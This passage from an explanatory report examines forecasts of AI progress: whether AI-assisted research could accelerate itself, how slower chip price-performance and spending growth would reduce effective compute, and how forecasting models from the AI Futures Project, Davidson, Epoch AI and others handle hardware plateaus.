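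The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be getting stronger. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months.

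This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the threshold in the same calculation falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. With the 1.57-fold rate from Patel and Han's small experiments, the threshold rises to about 37%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that this rate is the main uncertainty. In this model, AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks that only people can do will hold up the rest. At the same time, it must do each task with less compute, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli defines the return on each kind of improvement as the number of times the amount of research it makes possible doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The improvement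 is fast enough if this return exceeds 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Return in efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

The return in efficiency is close to 1 because the efficiency of AI models grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains, but in none of the fifth with the slowest. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability, because the simulations only combine ranges of published estimates.

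The estimate for capability relies on stronger assumptions. It combines the growing length of software tasks AI models can complete with the spread of lengths in a set of 96 test tasks. Tadepalli assumes AI research has a similar spread, so each doubling of the length AI can complete automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Research may also contain short tasks that AI can't do, such as judging which idea is worth pursuing.

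The two studies are compatible, because Cunningham and colleagues assess how much AI helps research now, whereas Tadepalli asks whether past rates of improvement would eventually lead to acceleration. Both allow for an acceleration that soon ends. If AI could reduce only one of two equal parts of training costs, eliminating it would only halve the total. Progress could also stay limited to tasks with easily checked results, such as optimising code. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or training could prevent some of the accelerations it predicts.

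## What does slower transistor scaling imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Slower progress in chips would slow AI only moderately as long as developers keep increasing their spending. On a logarithmic scale, better price-performance provides about 15% of the current growth in effective compute, while spending and better algorithms provide the rest. The effect would be much larger if spending growth also slowed, which could happen around 2028 to 2030. It would be larger still if algorithms improve only because developers have more and more compute for experiments.

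### The growth of effective compute

Since effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, its yearly growth is

growth in effective compute = spending growth × price-performance growth × algorithmic-efficiency growth,

where each term is the factor by which that quantity grows in a year. Spending growth here includes longer training runs, which get more operations out of each chip.

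Training compute for the largest models has grown up to 5-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year. Higher spending and longer training runs must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. If better algorithms contribute another factor of 3, effective compute grows up to 15-fold a year.

Suppose price-performance growth now falls to 1.1-fold a year, about the rate at which logic density grows on imec's roadmap. Buyers would get this rate if the price per unit of chip area stayed constant and nothing else improved. Effective compute would then grow about 11-fold a year. If spending growth also fell to 1.2-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 4.0-fold a year, compared with about 5.4-fold at the old rate of hardware progress.

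The inputs are uncertain: the 90% interval for price-performance growth is 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold a year, and estimates for algorithms range from 1.57-fold a year to far above 3-fold. The total annual growth factor in the first case is 7.9 instead of 15 if algorithms improve 1.57-fold a year, and 50 if they improve 10-fold. But the relative loss from slower hardware doesn't depend on the other factors. If price-performance growth falls from 1.49-fold to 1.1-fold a year, each year's total growth factor is 26% lower, and after five years developers have 4.6 times less effective compute than they would have had.

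The factor of 3.4 isn't purely spending either. Epoch AI's measure of price-performance largely leaves out shorter number formats, so the calculation wrongly counts the extra operations from a switch to 8-bit training as spending.

### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying the three factors assumes that each can change without affecting the others. But chip companies pay for research out of chip sales, so stagnant spending could slow hardware progress. Slower hardware progress also makes each improvement in AI more expensive, which could discourage investors or make developers spend more to compensate. The most important link is probably between compute and algorithms, because researchers need compute to test new methods and some methods work better at larger scale.

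Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the case in which this link is as strong as possible. They assume that algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to

A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how much harder improvements become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. After a while, the logarithmic growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too.

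The illustration fits this rule if λ/β = ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68 and experiment compute grows as fast as training compute. If training compute grows only 3.7-fold a year, algorithms improve by a factor of 3.7^0.68, or about 2.4, a year. The table compares this with a case in which algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of how fast compute grows.

| Spending growth | Price-performance growth | Effective compute, algorithms always 3× | Years to 1,000× | Effective compute, algorithms slow with compute | Years to 1,000× |
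|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4× | 1.49× | 15× | 2.6 | 15× | 2.6 |
| 3.4× | 1.1× | 11× | 2.9 | 9.0× | 3.1 |
| 1.2× | 1.49× | 5.4× | 4.1 | 2.7× | 7.1 |
| 1.2× | 1.1× | 4.0× | 5.0 | 1.6× | 14.8 |

While spending grows quickly, slower hardware progress delays a thousandfold gain by only a few months. Once spending growth has slowed, the delay is about one year if algorithmic progress is unaffected and almost eight years if it slows along with compute growth.

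The truth probably lies between the two versions. Whitfill and colleagues leave out research labour, so their model rules out a self-sustaining software feedback loop by assumption. They did test another part of the model, the effect of training compute on time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the AI model completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a power law with a single exponent fitted the relationship well. That supports using compute to predict time horizons, but it doesn't show that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

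### How forecasting models treat hardware

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, then projected when somebody could afford it. Its median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. The report treated the price of computation as a separate input and assumed it would halve every 2.5 years, making computation about 1,000 times cheaper over 25 years. If computation per dollar grew by 10% a year instead, it would become only 11 times cheaper. In a model of this kind, spending or algorithms would have to make up the difference, or the forecast date would be later. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* also has separate inputs for investment, hardware and algorithms, so users can test the effect of slower hardware progress themselves.

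Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses a similar compute requirement but also includes AI speeding up research. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates the increase in effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. Slower hardware progress delays the start of this process, but AI can recover some of the lost progress once it does much of the hardware research, as long as physical limits leave room for improvement.

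The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its model on trends in AI performance instead of comparisons with the brain. The model takes projected growth in compute and research staff as inputs, so slower hardware progress reduces the compute for both training and experiments. The model doesn't include AI speeding up hardware research, so AI can't make up the lost progress that way, as it can in Davidson's model.

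*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) gives a median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a developer's best programmers, up to five years later than the group's previous model did. About one year of the delay came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and about another from including experiment compute in the model. In most of the simulations, software provided most of the progress.

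Hardware matters even less in a simpler calculation that the AI Futures Project added in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimates that AI now makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. He expects coding to be fully automated when the speed-up reaches 20-fold. That figure must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Chips that companies start designing today would mostly arrive too late to affect that date.

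Slower hardware would matter more if AI takes longer than these forecasters expect. In December 2025, another of them gave a median of mid-2032 for automated coding, but a one-in-ten chance that it would come after 2085. In the AI Futures Project's model, compute and staff already grow more slowly in later years, which pushes late dates back further. The 2026 forecasts also describe the fastest technically feasible progress, so they leave out delays caused by governments or developers' own decisions.

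### The case for a slowdown

The most direct argument is that spending can't keep growing at its present rate. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) tracks the largest training systems, starting with the one OpenAI used for GPT-4.

| Year | Training system | 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
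| 2026 | OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | – | $770 billion |

In this series, speed grows about 3.55-fold a year and cost about 2.35-fold. Nesov considers the 2028 system barely affordable and expects nobody to pay for the 2030 one unless AI has become an enormous commercial success. After that, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov estimates at 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050. If price-performance grew 1.1-fold a year instead, it would take 80 years.

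Construction plans from 2026 are consistent with the 2028 figure. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach about 2.7 gigawatts by mid-2028. At the $32 to $57 billion per gigawatt given earlier, it would cost $87 to $155 billion.

Nesov adds that extra compute may bring less benefit because text is running out. Mixture-of-experts models need more data than ordinary ones to use their compute efficiently. By Nesov's estimate, a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets disclosed by early 2025 held about 40 trillion. Training on the same text a few times helps, but less with each repetition.

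Even willing investors may have to slow down, because larger projects take longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but needs about six months to buy tens of thousands, one to two years to build a datacentre, and four to five years if the order requires a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors usually want to see what one project earns before they pay for another ten times larger, so longer projects also delay the next investment. Epoch AI estimates that a company such as OpenAI would, as a result, have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035 instead of 2030. xAI built its first Colossus datacentre in 122 days, which shows that some of these delays are avoidable.

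Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a slowdown in compute spending would delay AI progress. They use OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and extend the trend in time horizons (the length of tasks AI models can complete) reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. If compute kept growing as before, models would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that level in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay grows to seven years, because models would reach this harder target later and more of the remaining progress would happen at the slower rate. These dates assume that computing per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, so a hardware plateau would add to the delays.

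The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning makes poor use of extra training compute and that most of its benefit comes from letting models write longer chains of reasoning. Developers have been able to increase reinforcement learning compute rapidly because it started out small. If it is a tenth of the compute used for initial training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by a factor of only 1.8, but the next tenfold increase raises it by a factor of 5.5.

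In February 2026, Ord estimated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that developers had about one such tenfold increase left before reinforcement learning matched initial training, and could manage another after that. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so nobody can check the prediction yet.

### The case against

The usual reply is that algorithms and hardware would keep improving even if spending stopped growing as a share of the economy. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* multiplies threefold yearly progress in algorithms by 1.4-fold yearly progress in hardware to get a tenfold gain in effective compute every 1.6 years. If hardware improved only 1.1-fold a year, a tenfold gain would take 1.9 years, so the argument would still hold if hardware progress slowed that much.

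Progress would be much slower if algorithmic improvements depend on growing compute. Under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, compute growth of 1.4-fold a year would bring algorithmic progress of only about 1.26-fold a year, and a tenfold gain from the two combined would take about four years. The disagreement about a slowdown is therefore largely about whether research can keep its pace with a nearly constant supply of chips, which remains unsettled.

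AI-assisted research could make algorithmic progress less dependent on compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, METR expected limits on compute to slow their growth "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to partly make up for this. It also expected AI to do a substantial share of AI research once models could handle tasks that take tens of hours. But automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments that can't run in parallel, and a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* concludes that this could delay runaway progress even after research is automated.

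Specialised chips and lower prices can also compensate for some of the lost hardware progress. Commenters on Nesov's post note that Nvidia earns high profit margins, which would probably shrink if demand stopped growing. Nesov answers that removing avoidable margins could cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%, which would save less than three of the 22 years. Better chip designs would also help only to a limited extent if developers can adopt each of them only once. One commenter nevertheless expects better hardware and more chip production to increase compute 1.56-fold a year after the spending boom. The 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years.

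A slowdown before 2030 is also far from certain. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* finds that current trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue until then, and names a change in investor sentiment as one of the more credible reasons they might not. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts considerably faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, revising an earlier expectation that it would be somewhat slower. One reason for the change is that simple improvements to the software around a model turned out to help a lot on very large programming tasks. Such gains need no new chips, but they may be hard to repeat.

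### How earlier predictions turned out

Grace (2017) compared prices and benchmark results and found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every 12 years, compared with every four years in earlier decades, though she warned that the data were messy. By more recent figures, AI chips improve by 41 to 49% a year, or tenfold every six to seven years. Even if Grace was right about hardware in general, AI compute grew rapidly after 2017 because developers spent more and bought chips designed for AI.

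A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk made a more specific prediction that proved wrong. It argued that slow growth in memory bandwidth might allow training compute to grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, in which case GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 25 times the figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, and OpenAI released GPT-5 the same year. Total bandwidth had grown with the number of chips, because each chip has its own memory, whereas the article had treated bandwidth as a limit on the whole training run.

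*The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel's essay for the OECD, has been more accurate so far. It cited industry expectations that the next doubling of transistor density would take ten years instead of two, and predicted that packaging, three-dimensional structures and cloud computing would keep computers improving anyway. imec's latest roadmap is only slightly more optimistic about density, which it expects to double about every seven years.

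Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than the model assumed, and newer data move its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group also estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90% of the pace in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chip production growing 1.65-fold and chip efficiency 1.35-fold. If efficiency grew only 1.1-fold, the stock would still grow about 1.8-fold a year.

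METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but in recent data they doubled closer to every four months. The AI Futures Project thinks growth may have sped up because companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning from 2024, in which case it should slow again once that training uses most of the compute. If Ord and the AI Futures Project are right, the recent trend overstates how fast AI can improve with steady growth in compute.

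Forecasters who expected an early slowdown mostly paid too much attention to one limit and too little to spending. Current warnings could still be right, because several of them are about spending. A company that spends $1 billion on a training system can multiply that spending by 100 more easily than one that spends $100 billion.

### The frontier, everyday use and small budgets

A hardware slowdown would affect the largest developers mainly by raising their costs. If price-performance grew 1.1-fold a year, a developer would have to increase spending 4.5-fold a year, instead of 3.4-fold, to keep training compute growing 5-fold. After three years, its budget would have to be 2.5 times as large as under the old rate of hardware progress. It would also need more electricity, because chips that improve slowly in price-performance probably improve slowly in energy efficiency too.

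For people who use AI, the price of a fixed capability matters more. If better algorithms cut that price by a factor of 3 each year and cheaper hardware cuts it by a factor of 1.49, a task that costs $1 today will cost about 1.1 cents in three years. If hardware contributes a factor of only 1.1, the task will cost about 2.8 cents. Existing capabilities would therefore keep getting cheaper in either case, provided algorithms keep improving at that rate. Generating text for a few users at a time depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs has improved by only about 8% a year. For that kind of work, hardware progress is already about as slow as in the pessimistic 1.1-fold case.

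The newest capabilities may still become more expensive to use. A developer pays for training once, but a longer chain of reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference, so he expects developers to rely increasingly on long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The two views are compatible, and the benchmark costs described earlier fit both.

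Research groups with fixed budgets stand to lose proportionally the most from a hardware slowdown, because they can't compensate by spending more. After ten years, the same money would buy them 54 times as much training compute if price-performance grew 1.49-fold a year, but only 2.6 times as much if it grew 1.1-fold a year.

The gap between smaller developers and the largest ones depends mainly on spending, because everyone benefits from better chips. But hardware progress affects how soon smaller developers can match a given model. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train, and a university can spend $1 million. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the university could train an equally good model after 4.6 years with fast hardware progress, or 5.8 years with slow progress. This assumes that new methods work as well in small training runs as in large ones, but the evidence on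 scale-dependent algorithms makes that doubtful.

### A plateau in 2028 or in 2040

The date when hardware progress slows matters more for longer-range forecasts. In the table, price-performance is assumed to grow 1.49-fold a year until the plateau and 1.1-fold a year afterwards.

| Year | Computing per dollar, plateau in 2028 | Computing per dollar, plateau in 2040 | Advantage of the later plateau |
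|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0× |
| 2030 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 1.8× |
| 2035 | 4.3 | 36 | 8.4× |
| 2040 | 7.0 | 266 | 38× |

*Computing per dollar in 2026 = 1.*

A plateau in 2028 would come at an especially bad time for developers because spending growth may also be slowing by then. Suppose spending grows 1.2-fold a year after 2028, whenever the plateau comes. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, a 2028 plateau would put developers 2.2 years behind where they would be in 2040 with a later one. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, the gap would be more than six years.

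The effects of an early plateau would take time to appear, because developers would still be installing chips they had ordered earlier, learning to use larger systems and improving their methods. By one estimate, in a reply to Nesov, if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not become obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. If forecasts such as Kokotajlo's are right, AI may already be doing much of the research by then, and the supply of chips would limit how much it could do.

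A plateau in 2040 would come after the median dates of all the current forecasts described here, so it would matter mainly if AI turns out to be much harder to improve than forecasters think. A plateau that late also requires hardware progress that the semiconductor industry hasn't planned. Growth of 1.49-fold a year would make computing per dollar about 120 times higher by 2038, but imec's roadmap shows logic density rising only 3.2-fold. Packaging, chip design, cheaper manufacturing and lower profit margins would have to provide the remaining 37-fold improvement. Shorter number formats would contribute little because Epoch AI's measure largely excludes them.

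An early plateau would help buyers with little money in one way, because old chips would stay competitive for longer. At the current rate of progress, a new chip offers 7.3 times as much computing per dollar as one from five years earlier. After a plateau, it would offer only 1.6 times as much. Owners could spread the purchase price over more years, and chips that large companies no longer wanted would still be worth buying second-hand, as long as electricity didn't cost too much.
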